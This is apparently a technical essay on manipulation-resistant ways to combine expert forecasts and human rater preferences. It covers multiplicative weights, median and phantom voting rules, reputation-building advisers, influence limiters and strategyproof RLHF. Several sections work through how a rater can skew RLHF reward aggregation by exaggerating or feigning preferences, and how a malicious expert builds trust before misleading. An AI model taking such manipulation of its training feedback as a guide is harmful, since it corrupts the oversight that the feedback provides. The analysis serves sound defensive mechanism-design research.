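Now suppose each rater wants the result near his ideal point and doesn't care whose report the system selects. If they all report honestly, the median is 0.2. A would like it higher, but raising his report above 0.6 changes nothing, and lowering it below 0.2 would bring the median down. C would like it lower and has the same problem in reverse. B already has what he wants. None of them can gain by lying, because the median depends on which side of it a report falls, not on how far away the report is.

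| Rule | Rater who wants weight or selection | Rater who wants a result near his ideal point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, with weights based on accuracy | Reports his belief | Exaggerates |
| Median | Copies the others | Reports his ideal point |

The median is no longer truthful in Hao and Duan's "online problem" because they replaced a rater who cares about the result with one who wants to be selected. Their wording suggests that repeated rounds are the cause, but their proof treats every pair in every round separately and would work just as well for a single vote.

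Wojtowicz and colleagues find a related pattern in RLHF, which approaches a strategyproof vote on each feature in the limit where a rater can misstate only which answer he prefers, not how strongly he prefers it.

In their 2026 paper, Hao and Duan no longer try to prove that the median is not truthful. They cite the economist Hervé Moulin's 1980 result that it is truthful for people with single-peaked preferences. Their new proof shows only that the median can have steadily growing regret even when every worker is honest, because it does not adjust over time to follow the most accurate one. Yet their conclusion still lists the median among methods that "are not truthful".

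## When a good record is a means to sway later decisions

The resident who wants a quiet street has a reason to limit his false reports. Each one reduces the weight the platform gives to his later reports, and if he sends too many, the platform will ignore him on the day he most wants the traffic gone. He still cares only about the outcome, but a good record helps him get it. Economists have studied advisers in this position since the 1980s, mostly in settings with one adviser and one client.

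### Earning trust and spending it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a client who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives he doesn't know. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly being accurate and useful, and at some point he may benefit from exploiting that credibility.

Whether a hostile adviser builds a good record first depends on the stakes. Suppose a client faces two decisions and follows the adviser's advice unless he has caught him lying. If the client decides wrongly, he loses whatever is at stake and the adviser, who secretly wants him to fail, gains the same amount. If he catches a lie, he stops listening and guesses, so he is wrong half the time. With 1 at stake in the first decision and 10 in the second, an adviser who lies at once can expect 1 + 5 = 6, while one who tells the truth first and lies second gets 10. With the stakes reversed, lying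 at once brings him 10.5 and waiting brings only 1. The hostile adviser is therefore honest when little is at stake and deceives when a lot is. A client who suspected him would discount his advice, which would shrink these gains but leave the adviser with the same trade-off.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that such relationships typically begin with trust-building and move on to exploitation, which destroys the trust. But a lie destroys trust only if the client can recognise it. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose private information is sometimes wrong, such as company insiders and stock-market gurus. Because even an honest guru makes mistakes, a dishonest one can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

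Suppose an honest guru's tips are right 80 percent of the time. An opportunist has equally good information but reverses every fourth tip, so he is right 65 percent of the time. An investor who starts out thinking the two types equally likely still puts the chance that the guru is honest at 36 percent after seeing one bad tip. If honest gurus were never wrong, that chance would be zero. An opportunist who reverses only one tip in 50 is right 78.8 percent of the time, and the investor could not reliably tell him apart from an honest guru even after 1,000 tips.

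Benabou and Laroque conclude that where truthfulness is hard to verify, markets may need restrictions on trading by insiders. Such restrictions target the adviser's stake rather than his record. Similarly, a company could keep people who profit from a particular answer off its rating panel.

### A well-meaning adviser with a suspicious opinion

Even an adviser who wants exactly what the client wants may give dishonest advice for the sake of a good record. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, begins with a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. Because a racist would also advise against it, giving her honest view would make the policy maker think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend affirmative action only so that he will listen to her good advice later.

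Another of Morris's examples is easier to put into numbers. An investor asks an adviser about a risky asset, which is as likely to do well as badly. Her private information is right three times in four. She may share the investor's interests, or she may be trying to get rid of surplus stock, in which case she always wants him to buy more. Suppose the investor gives each possibility 50 percent, and the biased adviser cares equally about this decision and a later one. In that case, the biased adviser always says "buy". If the investor expects a well-meaning adviser to be honest, he afterwards gives these chances that she is well-meaning:

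| Her advice | The asset does well | The asset does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 43% | 20% |
| Don't buy | 100% | 100% |

Because a biased adviser never says "don't buy", the adviser gains standing when she says it, even if she turns out to be wrong, and loses standing when she says "buy", even if she turns out to be right. Her standing affects how much she can sway the investor next time. If he is sure she is well-meaning, a later "buy" raises his estimate of the chance that an asset will do well from 0.5 to 0.75. If he thinks there is only a 43 percent chance that she is well-meaning, it raises his estimate to 0.57.

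With these figures, a well-meaning adviser with good news about the asset gains by hiding it if the later decision matters more than about 12 times as much as the present one. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, the first round of advice conveys nothing. As well-meaning advisers say "don't buy" more often, the investor learns less from hearing it and hardly reacts, so saying it falsely does less harm. Meanwhile, saying "buy" damages an adviser's standing so much, and persuades the investor so little, that even the biased adviser has no reason to say it. Advice becomes completely uninformative in this way only when the present decision is relatively unimportant.

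Tracking an adviser's reputation still has two benefits. A biased adviser sometimes tells the truth to protect her standing, which Morris calls the discipline effect, and the client learns whom to trust, which he calls the sorting effect. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm from well-meaning advisers who hide their views. That harm depends on which kind of bias the client suspects. In Sobel's model and in Benabou and Laroque's, the hostile adviser wants the client to be wrong, whatever the truth is. No particular recommendation looks suspicious, so a well-meaning adviser loses nothing by being honest.

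Morris assumes that the client can't commit in advance to rewarding accuracy, and says that the client generally would if he could. The multiplicative rule is such a commitment, so an expert who makes a suspicious-looking forecast gains if it proves right. A company could undo this advantage by also judging its raters in other ways. If managers suspect that some raters simply like blunt answers, a rater who has good evidence that a blunt answer is safer may choose the gentle one to keep her place on the panel.

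### The price of a lie over many rounds

A single exaggeration lowers Rater A's weight only slightly in the next round, but under the multiplicative rule the reduction carries over into later rounds. For a rough calculation, suppose three equally accurate experts forecast 10,000 events and each keeps a share of about one third. Freeman and colleagues' formula gives a step size of 0.0105. If one of the experts believes the probability of an event is 0.6 but reports 1, his expected loss rises by 0.16.

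His running total is then about 0.17 percent lower in every remaining round. The loss adds up to about 15 rounds' worth of his weight over 9,000 rounds, but less than a fifth of one round's worth over 100. His influence depends on his share of the total weight, which falls by only about 0.11 percent because the total weight falls too.

Suppose that in an ordinary round his vote moves the mean 0.15 in the direction he wants, as Rater A's honest vote does in the medical example (the mean is 0.15 without him and 0.3 with him). If he raises his report by *d* with *N* rounds left, he gains *d*/3 now and loses about 0.00105*Nd*² later, if he is honest from then on. His best *d* is about 159/*N*, up to the limit of 0.4.

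| Rounds left | Running total lost, in rounds | Share lost, in rounds | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 15 | 10 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1 |

In the early rounds, the expert is almost, but never completely, honest because he cares about later decisions. In roughly the last 400 rounds, he exaggerates as far as he can. A designer can weaken this effect by not announcing when the rounds will end. Komiyama and colleagues' method for experts who look ahead does not solve the problem, because it makes honesty best for an expert who values being selected, and this expert values what he can do once selected.

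In the table, every round is equally important. If one question matters to him 23 times as much as an ordinary one, he should exaggerate fully on it even with 9,000 rounds left. The ordinary rounds then correspond to Sobel's low-stakes decisions.

### One honest expert can be enough

Accuracy-based weights still have a strong argument in their favour, even when experts are dishonest. Freeman and colleagues allow an adversary to choose both the experts' beliefs and the results. Their proof that regret is at most 2√(*T* ln *K*) uses only the losses of the reports the system received, so the bound holds whatever the experts' motives.

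Roughgarden and Schrijvers point out that a bound on reported losses means little if the best expert misreports. But an honest expert reports what he believes, so if one of the three experts is honest and accurate, the system's total loss over 10,000 rounds will exceed his by at most 210, or 0.021 a round, whatever the other two do. The designer doesn't have to know which expert is honest. Even with 1,000 experts, all but one of them dishonest, the bound rises only to about 0.053 a round.

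An equal-weight mean lacks this protection, because its regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. So when a system makes a factual forecast thousands of times and can observe the results, a designer who worries about interested experts should still weight them by accuracy, and should recruit at least one good forecaster who has no stake in the results.

The bound limits total regret, but an expert who seeks influence may need to sway only one round. Suppose two experts copy the honest one for 9,999 rounds and so keep two thirds of the weight between them. On the one question they care about, the honest expert correctly reports 1 and they report 0. The aggregate is 0.33, so a company that acts only if it exceeds 0.5 wrongly does nothing. The system's regret is 0.44, far below the 210 the bound allows.

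Giving important questions more weight in the score is of limited help. Suppose one question counts for 1,000 ordinary ones. With the best step size that Freeman and colleagues' proof permits, the bound on total regret is equivalent to about 2,700 ordinary questions, more than the important question is worth. The designer would also have to know beforehand how much the expert thinks is at stake in each question.

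Experts lose less by lying if they collude. Under Freeman and colleagues' rule, the share that a liar loses goes to the other experts in proportion to their own shares. If one of three experts with equal shares lies, an accomplice receives half of what the liar loses. If nine of ten such experts collude and one of them lies, the group loses only a ninth of that amount. And if every expert reports the same wrong answer, regret is zero however far the aggregate is from the truth, because there is no better report to compare it with.

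None of this helps with Rater A's medical caveats, where no observable result can give him a record to protect.

### Experts who want the system to be wrong

Two papers examine how much damage the worst possible expert could do to a system that uses multiplicative weights. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System With a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2021) gives as one motivating example film-rating sites whose users misreport to push the result toward their own preferences, but its model has a saboteur. One honest expert predicts correctly with probability μ. The other knows every result in advance and tries to maximize the system's total absolute error. Both start with equal weight, and the system multiplies an expert's weight by a fixed factor whenever he is wrong.

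If the saboteur must choose all his reports before the first round, he can do little better than lie every time. The system soon ignores him, and its average error approaches 1 − μ, the honest expert's error rate. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, prove that a saboteur who can adapt as he goes can keep the long-run average error above 1 − μ, but not above 1 − μ².

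Suppose the honest expert is right 80 percent of the time and a wrong prediction halves an expert's weight. In their strategy, the saboteur lies whenever he holds half the total weight. If the honest expert is right in that round, the saboteur's share falls to a third. He then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which brings the saboteur's share back to a half, and he lies again. Much as Sobel's adviser would, he repeatedly builds trust and then uses it to mislead. In the long run, he tells the truth in 80 percent of rounds, yet he raises the average error from 0.20 to about 0.227. The theoretical ceiling is 0.36.

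The cycle works because the steps are large. When the dishonest expert loses half his weight, a single mistake by the honest expert reverses the loss. Bayraktar and colleagues show that shrinking the step size over time brings the average error back to 1 − μ. Their proof uses the same kind of regret bound that protects a forecast from any dishonest expert. After 10,000 rounds, their bound on the extra error is about 0.012 a round. A small fixed step chosen to suit the number of rounds also works.

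Large steps would make each lie do more damage to a liar's credibility, but they therefore also let him recover quickly. Small steps limit the total harm an outcome-seeker can do to accuracy, since he can't raise the total error by more than a saboteur who knows every result could. But they don't stop him from concentrating that harm on the questions he cares about. Etesami and colleagues mention a cautious attacker who also lies selectively, though for a different reason. He lies only when he knows the result and otherwise copies the honest expert to preserve his credibility.

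### Limiting the damage a rater can do

Recommendation sites face a related problem, because one person can open many accounts and companies pay for favourable ratings, as they once did on the article-sharing site Digg. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proposes an "influence limiter", which requires each rater to improve the recommendations before he can do them much harm.

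Ratings arrive one at a time. For each new rating, the system records how far it moved the prediction of whether a particular user would like an item. When that user later rates the item, the system works out how much the earlier rating reduced or increased the error, and adds the difference to the rater's account. On the next item, it scales down his influence so that

largest possible harm ≤ net good done so far + *c*/*n*.

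Here *n* is the number of false accounts the designer wants to withstand and *c* is the total damage he will tolerate from them. Each account starts with an allowance of *c*/*n*, and the harm it does can exceed the good it has done by no more than that amount, so *n* accounts together can add at most *c* to the total error. The guarantee holds regardless of how many raters are honest.

Suppose *c* is 1 and *n* is 100, which gives a new account an allowance of 0.01. The system predicts a 50 percent chance that a user will like a film, and the new rater wants to raise this to 90 percent. Under quadratic loss, that change would add 0.56 to the error if the user disliked the film, so the limiter lets him raise the prediction only to about 51 percent. If the user likes the film, his allowance nearly doubles. After seven such successes, he can move a prediction from 50 to 90 percent.

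Because allowances grow this way, the information the system discards from each genuine rater grows only with the logarithm of *n*/*c*, as Resnick and Sami prove. They also prove that no system with the same protection can do fundamentally better in the worst case, since a well-informed newcomer is hard to tell from a lucky guesser until he has rated many items. A system that could withstand an unlimited number of false accounts would therefore have to ignore every genuine rater too, which would make it useless.

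According to Resnick and Sami, attackers will have no incentive to attack if the damage is limited. This is true only of attackers whose gain depends on the net damage. A film producer could rate 50 obscure films accurately, then use the influence he earned to promote his own. Apart from the small starting allowance, users would on balance be no worse off than before he joined, but his film would still be recommended. Resnick and Sami contrast their limiter with a fixed cap on how much any one participant can affect each decision. A fixed cap would limit the producer's influence on his own film's recommendation, but it would also prevent reliable raters from earning more influence.

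The limiter also counts only immediate damage, but a false rating may distort how the system processes later ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a greater danger on recommendation sites than in betting markets, because an attacker who knows the site's algorithm can predict the effects.

The limiter does handle one matter of taste, whether a particular user likes an item, by scoring each rater against that user's own verdict. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol for people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. These methods can accommodate different tastes because different users can act on different advice. Raters A, B and C, however, are choosing one rate of caveats for a model that everyone will use, and a user's verdict that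 satisfied A could count as damage to B and C.

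## Voting rules that make exaggeration useless

Raters A, B and C want 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. They have no factual record that could raise or lower their influence, but the company can still change how it combines their reports. If A exaggerates by reporting 1 instead of 0.6, the mean rises from 0.3 to 0.433, but the median stays at 0.2.

### Single-peaked preferences

The median resists exaggeration when raters have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each rater likes the result less the further it moves from his ideal point in either direction. He may rank values on opposite sides of that point in either order, so if A's ideal point lies between 0.5 and 0.9, A may prefer either value.

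According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), the economist Duncan Black first discussed such preferences in 1948 and showed that the median is strategyproof and picks the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a two-way majority vote. In the medical example, B and C prefer 0.2 to anything higher, and A and B prefer it to anything lower, so 0.2 wins every such vote by two to one.

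The proof extends the earlier reasoning about A, B and C to any group. Let *m* be the median when one rater is honest. If his ideal point is above *m*, reporting any other value above *m* leaves the median unchanged, and a lower report can't raise it. The reverse holds if his ideal point is below *m*, and a rater who wants exactly *m* already has it. This is true whatever the others report, so raters don't need to guess each other's reports.

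Groups can't gain either. To raise the median above *m*, a group needs a member whose ideal point is *m* or less to report more than *m*. This moves the result away from his ideal point, so he loses by joining in.

*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that, under every strategyproof rule of this kind, anyone whose report is below the result could send the lowest possible value instead, and anyone above it could send the highest, without changing the result. For example, reports of 1, 0.2 and 0 still give a median of 0.2.

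Exaggeration never helps A, and it can hurt him. If B and C reported 0.7 and 0.9, A's honest report would give a median of 0.7, while a report of 1 would give 0.9, which is further from his own view. When he knows that the others are well below him, though, he loses nothing by exaggerating, and many people in Puppe and Rollmann's experiment voted falsely in a similar position. A company can therefore trust the median as a decision without trusting the individual reports, but it shouldn't average those reports later for another purpose.

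The guarantee fails if preferences have more than one peak. Suppose B wanted caveats on every answer, but thought that patients could get used to a model that often omitted caveats and would be caught off guard by one that rarely did. His favourite value would be 0, but he would prefer 0.6 to 0.1. If he honestly reports 0, the median is 0.1. If he reports 0.6, the median is 0.6, so he gains by lying. The guarantee also depends on raters caring about the result. A rater who wants the system to select his own report, as in Hao and Duan's analysis of the median, does better by copying the others.

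### Phantom votes

The ordinary median belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules that Moulin (1980) identified in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) restates his result for *n* people. A rule that ignores who sent which report and always gives a result between the lowest report and the highest is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the *n* reports and *n* − 1 fixed values, known as phantoms.

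A phantom acts like a voter who always sends the same report, so the proof for the ordinary median still applies. Three raters need two phantoms, and the designer chooses where to put them:

| Phantoms | Result if all are honest | Result if A reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (ordinary median) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 and 0 (lowest report) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 1 (highest report) | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 (evenly spaced) | 0.333 | 0.333 |

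Only the third rule responds to A's exaggeration, and it gives him a worse result than honesty would.

Evenly spaced phantoms give 0.333, the same value the raters reach under the mean when all three exaggerate. Renault and Trannoy's formula for that equilibrium is this median, with the running totals of the weights serving as phantoms. The match illustrates the revelation principle. As Caragiannis and colleagues explain, a designer can replace a rule that people manipulate with one that takes their honest values and applies the best manipulation for them. The result is the same, but A no longer has to work out what to report.

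Jennings and colleagues prove that evenly spaced phantoms give the only strategyproof rule that is proportional, meaning that when every report is 0 or 1, the result equals the share of 1s. If 51 percent of a large group report 1 and the rest report 0, this rule gives about 0.51, while the ordinary median gives 1.

Phantoms can also represent an interest that no voter has. In an example from Caragiannis and colleagues, people choose a common temperature for their building, and phantoms could represent society's interest in saving energy. Similarly, a company that thought 0.15 was a sensible rate could put both phantoms there. The result would then be 0.15 unless all three raters voted for a higher rate or all three voted for a lower one.

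### What truthfulness costs in accuracy

A company might want the mean of its raters' ideal points to estimate the mean of a larger population. Caragiannis and colleagues ask how much accuracy the company loses by using a truthful rule. They treat each rater's ideal point as a random draw from the population and measure the average squared error.

If the population follows a bell curve, the median is only modestly less accurate than the mean. Its squared error is about π/2, or 1.57, times as large, so the median of 157 people is about as accurate as the mean of 100.

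The loss can be much larger in a lopsided population. Suppose 51 percent of a very large group want 0 and 49 percent want 1. The mean is 0.49 and the median is 0, so the squared error is 0.24. For values between 0 and 1, the worst case approaches 1/4 as the group grows. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the best truthful rules reduce this worst case to 1/16.

Evenly spaced phantoms achieve the lower figure. In a large group, a result of *y* can differ from the honest mean by at most *y*(1 − *y*), which is never more than a quarter. The gap reaches a quarter when half the group want 0.5 and half want 0.

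The ordinary median isn't always the best truthful rule, even in a symmetric population. With an even number of people, averaging the two middle reports, as statisticians usually do, isn't truthful, because either middle person can shift the average. Choosing the lower or the higher of the two is truthful, and so is adding a single phantom report and taking the median. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that adding the phantom is at least as accurate as choosing the lower or the higher report, wherever the designer places the phantom.

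This is a loss only if the mean is the right target. The distances to the three raters' ideal points add up to 0.5 from the median of 0.2 and 0.6 from the mean of 0.3. A company that wanted to minimize this total would choose the median even if everyone were honest. When the best outcome conflicts with truthfulness, Procaccia and Tennenholtz argue in *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money* for accepting an approximately optimal result, which lets the designer secure honesty without payments.

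### More options and more scales

Taking the median requires options that lie along a line. When people may rank three or more possible outcomes in any order, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance and can produce every outcome is a dictatorship, which always follows the same person. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published this theorem separately in the 1970s. With only two outcomes, majority voting is strategyproof, because nobody gains by voting for the option he likes less.

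A small example shows where the trouble comes from. Three raters rank answers X, Y and Z:

- The first prefers X, then Y, then Z.
- The second prefers Y, then Z, then X.
- The third prefers Z, then X, then Y.

Suppose three raters rank the answers, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. No answer is the favourite of a majority, so a rule that chooses the majority's favourite whenever there is one must decide in some other way. If it picks X, the second rater, who likes X least, can claim that Z is his favourite. Z then has a majority and wins, and he prefers it to X. If the rule picks Y or Z instead, the rater who likes that answer least can use the same trick. If X, Y and Z were points along a line, in that order, single-peakedness would exclude the third rater's ranking, because it puts the middle option last.

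Ordinary reward modelling has no protection against this, since it ranks answers roughly as the Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's verdict, which turns the rule into the Copeland rule. That rule ranks answers by how many two-way majority contests they win. In the example each answer wins one contest, so if the system broke the tie in favour of X, the second rater's lie would work under this rule too.

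With several numerical scales, a company can take a separate median on each. This remains strategyproof if a rater's preference on one scale doesn't depend on the others and any combination of medians is allowed. In Puppe and Rollmann's budget experiment, three shares had to add up to 100, and that restriction made it possible to gain by lying.

Taking the median separately on each topic can also give a result that every rater likes less than some alternative. Suppose one rater wants the model to drop caveats on all medical questions but on no legal or financial ones, another wants this only for legal questions, and a third only for financial ones. On a scale from 0 (never drop caveats) to 1 (always drop them), the median is 0 for every topic, so the model always keeps its caveats. If raters judge a result by its straight-line distance from what they want, all three would prefer dropping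 caveats a third of the time on every topic, because that is 0.82 away from what each of them wants and the median result is 1 away.

### One strategic rater in RLHF

In RLHF the scales are features of an answer, such as its length or bluntness. Kleine Buening and colleagues show how one rater can manipulate two published methods designed for people with different values. The first method chooses the policy with the highest average reward across raters. Their example works equally well if one rater values only brevity and the other only warmth. The model can give a balanced answer, with half a point of each, or a curt one, with three quarters of a point of brevity and no warmth.

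| | Balanced answer | Curt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity rater, honest | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Warmth rater | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Brevity rater, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| New total | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The brevity rater doesn't mind warmth, but by pretending to dislike it he gets the curt answer.

The second method, MaxMin-RLHF, is designed to make the least satisfied rater as satisfied as possible. Suppose the other rater now values brevity and warmth at half a point each. The balanced answer gives both raters 0.5, while the curt one gives the brevity rater 0.75 and the other rater 0.375, so the method chooses the balanced answer. If the brevity rater again pretends to dislike warmth, his apparent satisfaction with the balanced answer falls to 0, and the method switches to the curt one. This raises his real satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75, so raters can have a reason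 to understate how satisfied they are.

A better method can't solve this for every set of preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, a strategyproof method may in the worst case achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. With a hundred raters, that is 1 percent.

The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature, and each voter becomes a rater who values his first choice at 1, his second at just under 1, and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then amount to a strategyproof election, so by Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem it must always follow one rater. If the other raters all rank his favourite last and his second choice first, following him gives total welfare of about 1, while his second choice would give about *k*, the number of raters.

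Using chance doesn't help. Gibbard extended the theorem to lotteries and showed that a strategyproof lottery can only mix dictatorships with rules that choose between two fixed options. Suppose every rater has a different favourite but all share a second choice. If the system picks a rater at random and chooses his favourite, total welfare is again about 1, whereas the shared second choice would have given nearly *k*. With enough other options, the rules limited to two options will rarely select the shared second choice.

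### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by restricting the problem, then apply a median to the raters' values. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit a separate set of values for each rater from his own comparisons, with one number per feature.
2. Around each fitted set, mark out the range of values that could plausibly have produced his labels. More comparisons make this range narrower.
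3. Pick one plausible set of values for each rater and take the median on each feature. Doing this for every possible pick gives a range of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest average reward it would earn under any of those medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The fourth step makes the method "pessimistic". It guards against policies that look good only because the data say little about them.

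Earlier, A got blunt answers by claiming that he valued bullet points at +2, when nobody cared about them. This fails under the median, because the median of 2, 0 and 0 is still 0. The median for bluntness is −1, so the model stays gentle.

If raters could submit their values directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof under its assumptions. In practice it has to infer the values from noisy labels, and the guarantee is approximate:

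gain from lying ≤ constant × κ × √(*d*/*n*),

leaving out a logarithmic term. Here *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons per rater. The coefficient κ is large when a rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies that the model might end up with.

Getting *n* high enough may take a lot of work from annotators. In one dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse, annotators made about 57 comparisons each and the researchers described the answers with 15 features, which makes the square root about 0.5. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 5,700 comparisons from every annotator.

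Raters may still exaggerate. One who slightly favours a feature might overstate how much he likes it so that noise doesn't make him appear to oppose it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a rater following a dominant strategy never reverses the direction of a preference, and that overstating its strength doesn't weaken their guarantee for the group. The guarantee limits the shortfall from the best policy to roughly √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), with the second term again depending on coverage. As the company adds raters, the first term falls but the second rises. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

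The method assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes that the model can produce any combination of average feature levels within fixed limits, such as more bluntness without more bullet points. The second assumption matters because linked features restore the incentive to lie. Suppose that blunt answers always use bullet points, gentle ones never do, and B now values bullet points at +2 and C at −2. If A honestly reports 0, the median for bullet points is 0, so a blunt answer scores −1 and a gentle one 0. If A claims +2, the median becomes 2, the blunt answer scores 1, and A gets the blunt answers he wants. If the features could vary independently, the same lie would produce gentle answers with bullet points, which would gain him nothing.

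As the number of raters grows, the method approaches the best policy only if the median and average agree in the population as a whole. The proof wrongly treats the gap between them as shrinking for any population without extreme outliers. If 60 percent of a population value bluntness at −1 and 40 percent value it at +2, the average is 0.2, which favours blunt answers, but the median is −1 however many raters the company hires.

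### Voting on each query

With unlimited data and separate features, only the direction of each median matters, so Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm is a majority vote on each feature. If most raters value bluntness, for example, the model becomes as blunt as it can. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead hold a vote on each query, which in their model is a user's question with two possible answers. They assume people's preferences are known and study how to combine them.

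For each query, the system counts how many raters prefer each answer. It may follow the majority, or give each answer with a probability equal to its share of the vote. The only requirements are that an extra vote for an answer never makes the model less likely to give it, and that the model follows a unanimous vote. Each rater's payoff is a sum over all the queries, and his vote on one query affects only that query. So voting for the answer he likes less never helps him, and he can't make his vote count more by claiming to feel strongly.

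A's ideal point of 0.6 might mean that he wants caveats dropped on 60 medical questions out of 100 and kept on the other 40. If the company asks him for a single number and uses the mean, he reports 1 to offset B and C. If it asks about each question separately, he can exaggerate only by voting against caveats on the 40 questions where he wants them. This deters him only if he cares about the individual answers, since a rater who cared only about the overall rate could still vote against caveats on all 100.

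When the model gives each answer in proportion to the votes that answer received, it behaves as if it picked a rater at random for each query and answered as he would. Economists call this a random dictatorship. A rater's report matters only if he is picked, and he then gets the answer he asked for, so he has no reason to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one trained model can reproduce the rule's average effect on every rater, exactly or as closely as the designer likes, by randomizing its answers.

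A voting rule that ignores how strongly people feel can choose an answer that is worse overall. Suppose one rater in ten would gain 10 points from a blunt answer and the other nine would each lose 1. The blunt answer has a net benefit of 1 point, but a random dictatorship chooses it only a tenth of the time, and a majority vote never does. In the worst case, a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. A rule that accounted for strength of feeling could do better if raters were honest, but it would give all ten a reason to exaggerate.

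Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the cost for real preferences. One of their datasets, Community Alignment, contains more than 200,000 comparisons of language-model answers by over 3,000 people in five countries. They fitted values for each of the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 comparisons, then calculated how much welfare each rule would deliver, compared with choosing answers by coin toss. They did the same for three other kinds of choice:

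| Choices about | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average share on the majority side |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 83% |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 80% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 76% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 71% |

A loss of 26 percent is well below the worst case, and losses are smaller where people agree more. Some annotators would still do worse than under a coin toss, but that is also true under ordinary RLHF and even under the policy with the highest total welfare.

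Much of the loss probably comes from the random draw. If everyone cared equally about a query that split them 80 to 20, a random dictatorship would achieve only 60 percent of the best welfare. A majority vote, which is also strategyproof, would achieve all of it, though it would leave the minority with nothing. The researchers also used choices that people had made with no reason to manipulate these rules. Their figures therefore estimate how much welfare strategyproof rules would lose, but not whether people would be honest under them.

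### When ordinary RLHF works like a vote

Ordinary RLHF pools all the labels without recording who gave them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can still come close to a strategyproof vote. If the training queries occur with the same frequencies as users' queries, the trained model delivers the same average amount of each feature as a system that answers every query by drawing a rater at random and copying that rater's label. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, that system is a vote on each query. If each rater's share of the labels is also the same on every query, the system is a random dictatorship.

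Kleine Buening and colleagues say that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof. The two papers are consistent because they allow for different lies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest rater who mildly prefers blunt answers chooses them only some of the time, perhaps 60 percent. If he supplies a third of the labels, he adds 20 percentage points to the model's rate of blunt answers. Choosing blunt answers 90 percent of the time would add 30 points, and always choosing them would add 33. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that with noisy labels, a rater always gains by overstating his preferences further, so he has no best report.

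A rater who chooses the blunt answer every time cannot exaggerate any further. If all the raters do this, ordinary RLHF becomes the strategyproof vote, so exaggeration by everyone pushes it toward a random dictatorship. The definition of honesty is odd here, because an annotator who is told to pick the better answer and always does so counts as exaggerating. For raters who are already decisive on every query, the difference is small.

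The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise also differ in that they estimate how strongly each rater values each feature and then trade those strengths off. A large false claim about one feature can therefore outweigh honest claims about others. Kleine Buening and colleagues' 1/*k* bound applies to questions with many possible answers, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues' result covers a choice between two. A chatbot can write any number of answers to the same question, so the difficulty that Gibbard and Satterthwaite identified applies again.

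Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof also assumes a model that gives answers in proportion to the labels. Developers often train more aggressively than that, and the proof doesn't cover the resulting models. For example, starting from even odds, a training strength of 3 turns a two-to-one majority in the labels into odds of eight to one.

### Weights that reports can't change

These guarantees require weights that don't depend on what raters report. Kleine Buening and colleagues count each rater once, and in a random dictatorship the designer sets each rater's probability before any reports arrive. The weights can be unequal. A company could count B's report three times because she is a doctor, and the median would still be strategyproof. Raters don't need to know their weights, as long as they can't influence them.

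Under a median, a rater who wants a certain outcome is honest partly because his report doesn't affect his weight. Accuracy-based schemes such as Freeman and colleagues' rule instead make a forecaster's weight depend on his report, so a forecaster who wants weight is honest.

Combining the two can destroy the second guarantee. Suppose the company decides two questions in a row with evenly spaced phantoms, and the raters want 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on both. After the first question, it drops the rater whose report was furthest from customers' verdict. Everyone expects that verdict to be 0, meaning that customers prefer the answer with caveats. The second question then has two raters and one phantom, at 0.5. If B and C are honest, A has these choices:

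| A's first report | First result | Rater dropped | Second result | A's total distance from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.333 | A | 0.2 | 0.667 |
| 0.19 | 0.2 | B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rule is strategyproof on each question taken alone, but A still lies on the first one. He accepts a worse result there to have a say in the second.

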